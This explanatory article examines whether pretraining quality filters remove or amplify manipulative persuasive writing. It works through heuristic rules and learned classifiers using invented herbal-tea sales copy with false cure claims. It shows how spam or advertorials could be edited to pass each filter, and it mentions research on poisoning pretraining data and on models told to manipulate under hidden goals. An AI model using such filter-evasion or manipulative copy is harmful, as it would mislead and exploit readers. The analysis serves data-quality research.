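# Do Quality Filters in Pretraining Remove or Amplify Manipulative Persuasive Writing?

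## What is manipulative persuasive writing, and what does it mean to remove or amplify it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their training text from the public web. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, or corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into one using ratings and examples of good answers. Because the web contains a lot of low-quality text, developers filter it before pretraining. Some filters are fixed rules, and others are small trained models that score each page for quality.

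Much of the web also exists to sell something, and some of that selling is manipulative. A fake testimonial by a good copywriter can be well written, unlike a page of repeated keywords, which is bad writing by almost any measure. Filtering might therefore leave a model with less manipulative writing to learn from, or with a better-written selection of it. To measure which happens, we need to define both manipulative writing and what counts as removing it.

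### Persuasion, promotion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses persuasion as the broadest term, covering any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. It defines rational persuasion as being open about its goal and offering facts and reasons that the other person can weigh. Manipulation bypasses that weighing, either by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses more on awareness, defining manipulation as influencing people, for some goal, without their full awareness or understanding.

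Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The candidates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) fall into three rough families. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, for instance by staying hidden. This covers subliminal advertising but not nagging or guilt trips, which the target notices. The second defines it as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, a misplaced emotion or a bad reason. The third defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion. Some clear cases seem to involve only trickery or only pressure, so some philosophers define manipulation as either one. Joel Rudinow, for example, defined it in 1978 as deception or playing on a supposed weakness.

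Manipulative writing here means text that persuades by hiding its purpose, misleading readers, or exploiting their weaknesses. This either-or definition doesn't explain what these methods have in common, but it is the most practical one for sorting web pages. Promotional writing is text whose main purpose is to sell or advertise. The two categories overlap, but much promotion is honest, and much manipulative writing, such as political smears, doesn't sell anything.

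Many definitions of manipulation require intent, but a web page doesn't record what its author intended. Even when the intent is known, manipulation can be hard to separate from rational persuasion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice because many exchanges contain both.

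Four invented texts about one product, a herbal tea, make the differences easier to see. The first is crude spam, meaning promotional text that is keyword-stuffed, repetitive or machine-assembled:

> Best sleep tea buy sleep tea cheap sleep tea online. Sleep tea best price sleep tea for sleep. Order sleep tea UK sleep tea USA sleep tea now.

Hardly anyone would find this persuasive. Its likely audience is a search engine, and it counts as manipulative mainly because it poses as a page for readers. A high-pressure sales page works on the reader directly:

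> Awake at 3 a.m. again? Every bad night does damage you can't undo. Our tea ends insomnia for good, but only 7 boxes are left at this price and the offer closes in ten minutes.

An advertorial is an advertisement in the form of an independent article:

> After nineteen years of night shifts I had given up on sleep. Then a colleague mentioned a tea that her grandmother swore by. I was sceptical, so I kept a diary. By the ninth night I was sleeping through. The makers have agreed to set aside a few boxes for our readers.

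And an honest product description is promotion without the tricks:

> This caffeine-free chamomile and lemon balm tea costs £6.50 for 20 bags. Many people enjoy a warm drink before bed. This tea does not treat insomnia. It is not suitable for people who are allergic to ragweed.

Consumer law draws similar lines. An annex to the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) lists 31 practices that count as unfair in all circumstances. Among them are falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time, falsely claiming that a product cures an illness, posing as a consumer, and paying for editorial content without making the payment clear. The sales page and the advertorial could break all four rules between them. But the first two rules cover only false claims, and a filter that has only the text cannot tell whether the seven boxes on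 the sales page really are the last seven.

In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act would ban false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

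Advertorials matter here because they look so much like ordinary articles. In *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected 186,000 advertising links from 450 news websites and searched the linked pages for advertorials with deceptive features. They compared 300 of these with 300 ordinary advertisements and 300 news articles. The advertorials had more text than either, and were closer in length to the news articles. Many had a legal disclaimer, typically about 96% of the way down the page. Some sites had identical comment threads, with the same users in the same order. The study did not examine training data, but it shows how little advertorials resemble the keyword spam described above.

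"Polished manipulation" here means manipulative writing that is fluent, complete and well formatted. It includes advertorials and skilled sales letters.

### From web page to training corpus

A page reaches a corpus through a chain of steps, any of which can change the mix of writing in it. A crawler downloads the page; most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Extraction software strips out menus and layout and keeps the main text. Rule-based filters, also called heuristic filters, apply fixed tests to countable features such as length, repetition or punctuation. Deduplication deletes copies and near-copies. A quality classifier, a small trained model, then scores each remaining page, and developers keep the pages above a threshold or sort pages into quality tiers by score. Some developers add rephrasing, in which a language model rewrites pages in a cleaner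 style before training. The order varies; *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) drew on a corpus that was deduplicated before the cleaning rules were applied.

### The commercial-bias scale

Nobody can read a web-scale corpus, so any estimate of what survives these steps depends on automatic labels. There is no standard label for manipulation, and the nearest substitute available at scale comes from *propella-1*, in which Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained a family of small language models to label 18 properties of a document and released more than three billion sets of labels. One property, commercial bias, rates on a five-level scale how far commercial interests affect a page's objectivity and informational value.

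| Level | Definition | Typical pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | No sign of commercial influence; the page sets out only to inform or teach | Academic papers, objective journalism |
| Minimal | Products or services may come up, but the tone stays balanced | Even-handed product reviews |
| Moderate | A mix of information and promotion that is still useful | Company blogs with useful content, sponsored articles of real value |
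| Heavy | Mostly promotion, with some information and a lot of marketing language | Marketing disguised as information, slanted product comparisons |
| Pure marketing | No real informational value beyond the promotion; the text exists to drive sales | Sales pages, advertising copy, brochures |

The scale is only a proxy for manipulation, and in places a poor one. Sales pages, even honest ones, typify its top level, "pure marketing". Marketing disguised as information sits one level lower, at "heavy", although it fits the definition of manipulation much better because it hides its purpose. A rise from "heavy" to "pure marketing" can therefore mean that the writing is more open about its purpose. The tea description might score "moderate" or higher even though it mentions a drawback. A well-disguised advertorial might pass for an even-handed review and score "minimal".

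Conversely, manipulative writing that sells nothing should score low under the rubric's wording, because it involves no commercial interest. Examples are a leaflet that frightens people into voting a certain way, or a sermon that uses guilt to persuade. (This is an inference from the definitions Idahl and colleagues used; they did not test it.) *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of media bias and propaganda techniques, lists commercial bias as one type among many. Linguists similarly divide texts by register, a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose. In the scheme that Myntti and colleagues used, advertisements and commercial sites belong to a register called "Informational Persuasion", while religious sermons fall under "Opinion", so a count of advertising would miss the sermons.

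Idahl and colleagues' rubric lists spam as an example of "unacceptable" content quality and keyword-stuffed articles as an example of "empty" information density. Both properties are separate from commercial bias, so a researcher could combine the labels to find pages that are both heavily commercial and well written, which comes closer to polished manipulation than either label does alone. The labels do contain errors, however, and Idahl and colleagues checked their models on 3,000 documents against the answers of a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, not against human readers. If both their models and Gemini fail to detect the same subtle advertising, that check would not reveal the error.

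### Removed and amplified at once

Suppose the labels were perfect. There would still be two ways to describe what a filter does to a kind of text. One is to count how many of its pages the filter discards. The other is to ask whether it makes up a larger or smaller part of what remains, and for that the natural measure is the enrichment ratio:

enrichment ratio = share among the pages kept ÷ share before filtering

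A ratio above 1 means the filter has amplified that kind of text, and below 1 means it has thinned it out. The same number comes from comparing keep rates. If a corpus of *N* pages contains *n* pages of some kind, and the filter keeps *K* pages in all, *k* of them of that kind, then

(*k*/*K*) ÷ (*n*/*N*) = (*k*/*n*) ÷ (*K*/*N*)

The right-hand side is the keep rate for that kind of text divided by the overall keep rate. So a kind of text makes up a larger share of the data after filtering whenever the filter keeps it more often than average, even if the filter removes most of it.

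In a hypothetical crawl of 1,000 pages, 100 are crude spam, 100 are polished manipulation and 800 are everything else. A strict filter keeps 1% of the spam, 20% of the polished manipulation and 10% of the rest.

| Kind of page | Before | Keep rate | After | Share before | Share after | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude spam | 100 | 1% | 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| Polished manipulation | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10% | 19.8% | 1.98 |
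| All manipulative pages | 200 | 10.5% | 21 | 20% | 20.8% | 1.04 |
| Everything else | 800 | 10% | 80 | 80% | 79.2% | 0.99 |
| All pages | 1,000 | 10.1% | 101 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The filter removes 179 of the 200 manipulative pages, or 89.5%. But manipulative pages make up 20.8% of the pages that survive, up from 20% before filtering, so it is accurate to say either that the filter removes most of the manipulation or that it slightly amplifies it. The larger change is in the make-up of the manipulative pages. Half of them were crude spam before filtering, but 20 of the remaining 21 are polished.

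Which description matters more depends on how the developer trains. If the training budget is fixed and the crawl is large enough to fill it, the share matters more. A million pages drawn from the unfiltered crawl would include about 200,000 manipulative ones, 100,000 of them polished. A million drawn from the filtered version would include about 208,000, about 198,000 of them polished. If the developer instead trains just once on the pages that pass the filter, the model trains on far fewer manipulative pages in total than it would without filtering.

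The enrichment ratio also depends on whether we count pages or words. Models learn from words rather than pages, and Papadogiannakis and colleagues found that advertorials tend to be long. If every polished page in the example were twice as long as the others, manipulative writing would rise from 27.3% to 33.9% of the words, and the enrichment ratio would rise from 1.04 to 1.24, even with the same filter.

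The answer also depends on the starting point, because ratios from successive steps multiply. If the rules halve the share of some kind of text (a ratio of 0.5) and the classifier then raises it by 60% (1.6), the whole pipeline has a ratio of 0.8. That is a reduction from the raw crawl, but someone who measured only the classifier would report amplification.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

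The worry about filters and manipulation contains three separate claims. The first is that manipulative or promotional text remains in the data that developers train on. A good sample of the final corpus can establish this. Idahl and colleagues found heavily commercial pages even in the "high" quality tier of one large corpus. This alone doesn't show whether the filter helped or hurt, because such pages may have been far more common before filtering.

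The second claim, selection, is that a filter keeps this kind of text at a higher rate than other text. Testing it requires either the same labels before and after filtering or a keep rate for each kind of page. The labels must also distinguish spam from polished copy. In the worked example, a single "manipulative" label would give a ratio of 1.04, and a researcher might reasonably conclude that the filter had little effect.

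The third claim, about behaviour, is that training on such text makes a model more manipulative or more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Counting pages cannot show this. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in how much of this text they learn from, then compare their behaviour, ideally both before and after post-training, because post-training can suppress or create such behaviour.

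Even then, a model that can write a hard-sell letter does not necessarily pressure people unasked. Akbulut and colleagues tested the two separately in experiments with 10,101 people. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal without telling it to use those tactics, and told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour.

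## What do extraction and rule-based filters catch?

Most display advertising never enters a training corpus, because it isn't in the page the crawler saves. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined 1,056,481 advertising slots on 330,567 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot. Of these, 92.9% were empty placeholders, 6.9% were fragments the researchers could not classify, 0.15% were image banners, and none held a text advertisement.

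When a site sells space through a network such as Google AdSense, its page contains an empty slot and a short script. The reader's browser runs the script, the network holds an auction among advertisers, and the winning advertisement fills the slot. Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it, without running the script, so the slot stays empty. A crawler that ran scripts as a browser does would collect hardly any more advertising text. When Graf and colleagues reloaded 10,000 of the pages with scripts running, 75.9% of the slots filled with a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. Another 5.6% contained text, all of it either Google's automatic topic links or stray code.

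The count covers only advertisements that networks place automatically. It leaves out native advertising (paid content styled like the site's own articles), sponsored articles, affiliate links and banners that the publisher sells directly. Publishers put this material on the page themselves, so a sponsored article is normally part of the saved page like any other article. The advertising that drops out first is therefore the kind that readers can most easily recognise. Most reader comments, including planted ones, are also part of the saved page, and text extraction kept most of the comments that the researchers inserted into saved pages.

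How much text survives the next step, extraction, depends a lot on the software. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) extracted 54.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from 10,000 crawl files with a tool called Resiliparse, but only 35.5 billion from the same files with Trafilatura. Their own extractor scores each region of a page by how much text it holds, how much of that text consists of links, and how deep it sits in the page's structure. An advertorial should score well because it is a long block of prose where an article would go, while a sidebar of product links should score badly.

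### What the rules measure

Pipelines often begin with a blocklist of web addresses. FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, uses a list that targets adult sites. The list used for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also covers spam. A blocklist does little to filter out an advertorial on a newspaper's website unless the developer blocks the whole site.

Many of the other rules come from *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model. Gopher's developers dropped pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, or with an average word length outside 3 to 10 characters. They also dropped pages with more than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words, and pages made up almost entirely of bullet points. Other rules limit repetition. In the version Gowtham and colleagues use, the most common pair of words and repeated lines may each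 make up at most 20% of a page's characters.

These rules differ in how much they remove. On part of a 2025 crawl, the repetition limits removed 14.9 million pages and the minimum length removed 9.0 million, while the limit on hash signs and ellipses removed 69,650. The repetition limits should affect keyword spam the most, because it works by repeating a search phrase.

Gopher's rules also require at least two stop words, meaning very common words such as "the". *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, explains that stop words don't indicate quality, but that their absence helps to identify gibberish, boilerplate and text in the wrong language. A page of keywords can easily contain two stop words. The rule removed 0.05% of pages in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025). Gowtham and colleagues added a stricter test, which requires stop words to make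 up at least 20% of the page. It removed 6.6 million pages, about 16 times as many as the two-word minimum, even though it ran only on pages that had passed the earlier rules.

C4, a corpus that Google researchers described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), keeps only lines that end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. This rule deletes much commercial text, such as price lists, product names and "Add to basket" buttons, but keeps "There are only seven boxes left!" because it ends in an exclamation mark. C4 also requires at least five sentences per page and three words per line according to the 2019 paper, though *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives three sentences and five words. Its word list removes any page containing an obscene term, which catches some pornographic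 spam but not ordinary sales language.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that C4's punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of tokens. They judged this excessive and looked for gentler rules, starting from an unexpected result of deduplication. They had removed duplicates across 96 crawls, working backwards from the newest, and the text left in a 2013 crawl was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting. Deduplication therefore seems to have increased the share of promotional text in that crawl, though the researchers judged this by eye and gave no counts.

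They then used the two versions of the 2013 crawl as samples of good and bad data, compared them on more than 50 statistics, and drew up 16 candidate rules. The three that most improved test scores remove a page if:

- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (10.14% of tokens removed);
- at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines (12.47%);
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.73%).

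Together the rules removed about 22% of tokens. They are indirectly linked to advertising, because the bad sample contained more of it. But Penedo and colleagues chose the rules for their effect on general knowledge and reasoning tests, and did not measure how much advertising they removed.

### How much Olmo 3's rules removed

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives removal figures for each step. Together, the steps reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion before deduplication. The last column below is calculated from the paper's percentages.

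| Step, in order | Removed, as a share of the starting pool | Removed, as a share of the pages still left |
|---|---|---|
| Web address blocklist | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Length | 40.4% | 40.8% |
| Symbols | 22.1% | 37.7% |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| Line removal | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| English only | 2.4% | 11.5% |
| Questionable sentences | 3.7% | 19.4% |

The first four steps add up to the 76% that Ettinger and colleagues attribute to their rules. The remaining steps bring the total to about 85%.

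The line-removal step deletes lines with too many digits and lines containing stock phrases such as "items in cart" or "read more...". It removes a whole page only if almost no text is left. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) filters out similar phrases, along with lines written mainly in capitals. It is stricter about whole pages, dropping any page where the flagged lines contain more than 5% of the words.

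The last step adapts two tests from *MADLAD-400* (2023), a multilingual corpus. A sentence is questionable if many of its words start with a capital letter, or if it matches any of a list of "cursed" patterns, which include placeholder text and words in spaced-out capitals. Olmo 3's developers dropped a page if at least 20% of its sentences were questionable or if it had fewer than five sentences.

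The table does not separate promotional pages from others, so their enrichment ratio cannot be calculated from it. About 15% of the pool survived, so even if every promotional page had passed, their share would have grown by a factor of at most about 6.6. The same limit applies to recipes and news reports, since any tidy English prose gains share when most of the pool is fragments, junk or text in other languages.

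The largest step, the minimum length, probably favours advertorials. Of the four short texts about sleep tea in the previous section, the spam has 28 words, the sales page 35, the honest description 37 and the advertorial 52. A 50-word minimum would discard the honest description and keep only the advertorial. Real product pages are often longer than these texts, so the example exaggerates the effect, but Papadogiannakis and colleagues found that advertorials had more text than ordinary advertisements.

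### Three pages through the rules

To see what the other rules do, we need a spam page and a sales page long enough to pass the length test. A slash marks each line break. The keyword-stuffed page reads:

> buy sleep tea online best sleep tea cheap sleep tea / sleep tea deals and sleep tea offers discount sleep tea / order sleep tea uk order sleep tea usa sleep tea / sleep tea reviews sleep tea prices natural sleep tea shop / strong sleep tea herbal sleep tea the sleep tea store / sleep tea delivery sleep tea samples sleep tea gift boxes

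The shouting sales page reads:

> ARE YOU STILL LYING AWAKE EVERY NIGHT WHILE YOUR HEALTH QUIETLY SLIPS AWAY? / CLAIM YOUR BOX NOW! / Our tea ends insomnia for good, and doctors do not want you to know. / ORDER YOUR TEA TODAY! / Every bad night does damage that you can never undo. / CLAIM YOUR BOX NOW! / THE LAST SEVEN BOXES WILL BE GONE BEFORE THE END OF THE DAY! / ORDER YOUR TEA TODAY!

The third page is the previous section's advertorial, in which a night-shift worker keeps a sleep diary. It is a single paragraph, so it counts as one line. Bold marks figures that break a rule. A line counts as repeated from its second copy onwards.

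| Test and source | Keyword page | Shouting page | Advertorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words: at least 50 (Gopher) | 60 | 66 | 52 |
| Average word length: 3 to 10 characters (Gopher) | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Stop words: at least 2 (Gopher) | 2 | more than 2 | more than 2 |
| Characters in the most common word pair: at most 20% (Gopher) | **50%** | 6% | 4% |
| Lines ending in punctuation: more than 12% (FineWeb) | **0%** | 100% | 100% |
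| Characters in repeated lines: under 10% (FineWeb) | 0% | **12%** | 0% |
| Lines shorter than 30 characters: under 67% (FineWeb) | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Words in lines mainly in capitals: at most 5% (RefinedWeb) | 0% | **64%** | 0% |
| Sentences mostly in capitals: under 20% (Olmo 3) | 0% | **75%** | 0% |

The keyword page fails because "sleep tea" appears 18 times and fills half the page, and because no line ends in punctuation. It barely passes the stop-word rule, with one "and" and one "the". Those two words make up only 3% of its words, so it would fail the 20% test that Gowtham and colleagues added.

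The shouting page passes C4's punctuation rule because every line ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Its repeated order lines fill 12% of the page, which exceeds FineWeb's limit but not Gopher's original limit of 20%. It fails both rules that count capitals.

The advertorial passes every test, including the five-sentence minimum, which it meets exactly. None of the tests checks who paid for the article or whether the night-shift worker exists.

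The shouting page would also pass every test in the table after a light edit. With ordinary sentence case and the second copy of each order line deleted, it would have 58 words, six sentences and no repeated lines. It would still contain the miracle cure, the suppressed secret, the frightening claim about permanent damage and the line about the last seven boxes.

### Bad formatting as a clue to manipulation

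The rules measure form, so they catch manipulation only when it is badly written, repetitive or oddly laid out. They still catch more than one might expect, because capitals, one-line paragraphs and repeated calls to action are common in real sales copy, including copy that works. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that the irrelevant lines left after extraction were mostly menus, calls to action and social media counters. In the 2025 crawl, the rule against lines mainly in capitals removed 348 million tokens, ten times as many as the rule against prompts such as "Follow us" and "Subscribe now". Some of those capitals must have been headings and legal notices, so the figure doesn't show how much sales copy was removed. But the rules probably reduce the number of hard-selling pages and leave the more restrained ones in place.

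A skilled seller can also include more flagged text by writing a longer page, because most of the limits are percentages of the page. Under RefinedWeb's 5% limit, a 3,000-word sales letter can have 150 words in all-caps or other flagged lines, while the 66-word page above can have three.

The rules also miss some crude spam. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) built further filters on top of FineWeb and printed some of the pages that had passed its rules. One repeats search phrases about an Indian actor's marriage at great length, in scrambled order, then ends with a tidy paragraph advertising a web-design agency. The scrambling may have kept exact repetition below the limits, and the closing paragraph may have satisfied the punctuation rule because the page has very few lines. The researchers chose these pages to demonstrate their own filters, so the examples show that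 such spam can get through but are little evidence of how often it does.

Some cleaning steps do respond to what a text is about. Ettinger and colleagues removed academic PDFs from Olmo 3's data if spam and search-engine keywords exceeded 0.4% of the words, but they did not apply this filter to web pages. *UltraX* (2026) instructs a language model to delete advertisements, affiliate links, promotions for paid courses and pleas such as "Smash that like button", while keeping the original wording of everything else. A model can recognise a sales pitch even if it contains no stock phrases or capitals.

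However, deleting only the pitch could backfire. The obvious sentence to cut from the tea advertorial is the last one, in which the makers set aside a few boxes for readers. Cutting it would remove the only clue that the text is an advertisement and leave what looks like a sincere story about a tea that cured someone's insomnia.

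## What do learned quality classifiers reward?

The advertorial about sleep tea passed every rule in the previous section, but in many recent pipelines it would also have to pass a quality classifier. Unlike most of the rules, a classifier responds to what a page is about and how it is written, so in principle it could separate an article from an advertisement that looks like one. Whether it does depends on its training examples.

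### How a classifier scores a page

Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish documents that stand for good text, such as Wikipedia articles, from a random sample of ordinary web pages. Software first converts each document into numbers. These may be counts of words and word pairs, or an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that roughly captures the text's subject and style. A simple statistical model then learns which numbers separate the two groups, and developers use it to give every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1.

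Nobody picks out bad pages for the second group. A random sample of the web includes excellent articles as well as junk, so the model learns only how the good examples differ from web pages in general. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of an ideal classifier as

score(*x*) = *p*good(*x*) ÷ (*p*good(*x*) + *p*web(*x*))

Here *p*good(*x*) is the probability of a page like *x* among the good examples, and *p*web(*x*) is its probability among ordinary pages. The formula assumes equal numbers of both in training. Dividing the score by one minus the score and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

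log-odds(*x*) = log *p*good(*x*) − log *p*web(*x*)

If a kind of page makes up 2% of the good examples and 1% of the web, its log-odds are log 2, or about 0.69, and its score is 0.67. If it makes up 1% of the good examples and 10% of the web, its score is 0.09. The score estimates how much more typical a page is of the good examples than of the web. Honesty raises a page's score only if it is more common among the good examples than on the web and can be detected from the page's words or embedding.

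Many developers use fastText, a text-classification program that is fast enough to score billions of pages. In a simplified version, every word and word pair has a weight, and the log-odds are the sum of the weights on the page. Take two invented sentences from advertisements for the tea:

> Order now because there are only seven boxes left.

> People drink chamomile in order to sleep because it calms the nerves.

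The weights below are also invented, and all other words and pairs count as zero.

| Word or pair | Sales sentence | Explanatory sentence |
|---|---|---|
| order | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| because | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| order now | −1.6 | |
| boxes left | −0.5 | |
| in order | | +1.1 |
| it calms | | +0.8 |
| **Log-odds (sum)** | **−2.0** | **+2.0** |
| **Score** | **0.12** | **0.88** |

The word pairs distinguish "order now" from "in order to", which a count of single words would confuse. But the weights don't depend on whether seven boxes are really left or whether chamomile calms anything. Explanation can also make up for a sales pitch. A page with one sentence like the first and two like the second would total +2.0 and score 0.88. The real program averages the weights rather than adding them, so long pages get less extreme scores, but a page with a positive total still has a positive average.

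### Wikipedia and GPT-3's reference texts

CCNet, a pipeline from 2020, took Wikipedia as its standard and used no classifier. As Penedo and colleagues describe the method, it keeps pages with low perplexity under a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a page of *n* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(word | preceding words))

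A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. The model predicts each word from only the few words before it, so a page has low perplexity when its short word sequences resemble Wikipedia's. This measure uses only the first half of the log-odds formula because it doesn't compare the page with the rest of the web. An advertorial in an encyclopaedic tone should score better than a chatty but honest product review.

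OpenAI's 2020 filter for GPT-3 used a classifier. Its examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI also kept some low-scoring pages at random. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from its published description, using weights for words and word pairs. They trained it on 240 million words of good examples and the same amount of Common Crawl. It told the two apart with 91.7% accuracy.

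They then tested whether its scores tracked the reliability of news by comparing 9,900 articles from outlets that a fact-checking site rated reliable with 7,700 from outlets it rated unreliable. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, the test should have detected a gap of about two percentage points in the share of articles above any given score, so any real difference was probably tiny. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and some articles from the unreliable ones were presumably accurate. But an article claiming that Germany was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93, and another that blamed the public's response to COVID-19 on government "psy-ops" scored 0.98.

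The classifier could not detect unreliable news, but subject matter had a much larger effect on its scores. Gururangan and colleagues also used it to score 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. Its scores were only weakly correlated with human examiners' marks (r = 0.12), while the essay question explained most of the variation. The average score was between 0.04 and 0.22 on seven of the eight questions and 0.74 on the eighth, which asked whether advertisements make products seem much better than they are. Essays on that question presumably used more of the vocabulary found in news and reference works.

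Among 10,000 opinion pieces from American school newspapers, doubling the length raised the score by about 9 percentage points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by about 5. This classifier should therefore give a low score to a short sales page that keeps addressing "you" and a higher score to a long, impersonal article planted by the same company.

### Answers to questions: DCLM

*DataComp-LM* (2024), usually shortened to DCLM, trained its filter with answers to questions, instead of reference works, as the good examples. These made up about half of the roughly 400,000 training documents and came from two sources. OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and responses for training assistants. ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and vote on the answers. The other half of the training documents was a random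 sample of web pages that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules. DCLM trained a fastText model on both halves and kept the 10% of pages that the model scored highest.

They chose these examples because models trained on the resulting data scored better on tests. The table shows average scores over 22 tasks for models with 7 billion parameters, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

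| Good examples | Share of pages kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and upvoted links, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Upvoted links only | 10% | 34.7 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 |

In a separate comparison with smaller models, data cleaned only by RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication gave a score of 27.5. Adding perplexity filtering raised the score to 29.0, and adding the fastText classifier instead raised it to 30.2.

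High-scoring pages read like good answers. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) likewise describes the score as resemblance to a set made up mostly of instructions and question-and-answer text. Forum votes probably favour clear, satisfying answers, but most voters can't check whether an answer is correct or whether its writer has something to sell.

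A preference for answers also penalises good writing in other forms. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, examined a classifier trained on the same sources as DCLM's. The classifier gave many well-formed, informative pages a 0% chance of being high quality, and the paper suggests that it had learned to mark down news articles and other text outside the question-and-answer format. If so, it might reject an advertorial written like a newspaper feature but accept one headed "Why do I keep waking up at 3 a.m.?"

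This sort of classifier probably still penalises ordinary sales copy. Shopping pages are common on the web but rare among forum explanations, so words such as "checkout" and "delivery" should get negative weights. The classifier would penalise honest and dishonest product descriptions about equally, because they share most of this vocabulary.

Some developers do try to screen out promotional text. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* describes its final fastText classifier as a way to separate informative pages from well-formed but generic or promotional text. The classifier can achieve this aim only to the extent that its good examples and its web sample happen to differ in how promotional they are.

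### Educational value: FineWeb-Edu

To select FineWeb-Edu from the FineWeb corpus, Penedo and colleagues used a language model's judgement instead of a set of good documents. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Running it on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to predict its ratings from a page's embedding. They rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept the pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens (about 9%) and cut the share of business, travel and property pages. On held-out pages, the small model's decisions at this threshold matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%, which accounts for both missed and wrongly accepted pages.

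Penedo and colleagues published the full prompt they gave Llama. A page earns points one at a time, and each criterion also covers how much other material the page may contain.

| Point | What the page must offer | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information relevant to educational topics | May include "advertisements and promotional material" |
| 2 | Some elements of education, without a close fit to educational standards | May mix in non-educational material and be superficial or disorganised |
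| 3 | Coherent text suitable for teaching, with key concepts relevant to school curricula | May include "some extraneous information" |
| 4 | Clear, consistent and highly useful text at grade-school level, like a textbook chapter | Minimal irrelevant information |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching text that is thorough and easy to follow | No non-educational content |

A page with advertisements can still earn the first point if it also has some basic educational information, but a page with only advertising earns no points. To score 3, a page must be coherent and introduce something a school might teach, but it can still contain a sales pitch if the pitch counts as "extraneous". Even at the top of the scale, advertising counts against a page because it is irrelevant. None of the five criteria mentions accuracy, sources or the author's interests.

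The effective threshold is also slightly lower than it looks, because a prediction of 2.6 rounds up to 3.

By these criteria, the sales page for the tea should get 0 or 1, because it teaches nothing. The night-shift worker's story probably does little better. But a seller could write a different advertorial:

> Why do we wake at three in the morning? Sleep comes in cycles of about ninety minutes, and most of our deep sleep falls early in the night. Darkness prompts the brain to release melatonin, a hormone that helps to time sleep. Chamomile tea restores melatonin in people who have lost it. In a trial of forty households, nine in ten people were sleeping through by the second week.

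The first half is school biology. The claim about chamomile is false and the trial is invented, but both are written in the same explanatory style, so they look like part of the lesson. The prompt, read strictly, gives no reason to deduct points for either. Llama might still deduct points, because a model of its size has learned a fair amount about medicine and advertising, and the small model could learn some of this tendency from Llama's ratings.

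### Style without substance

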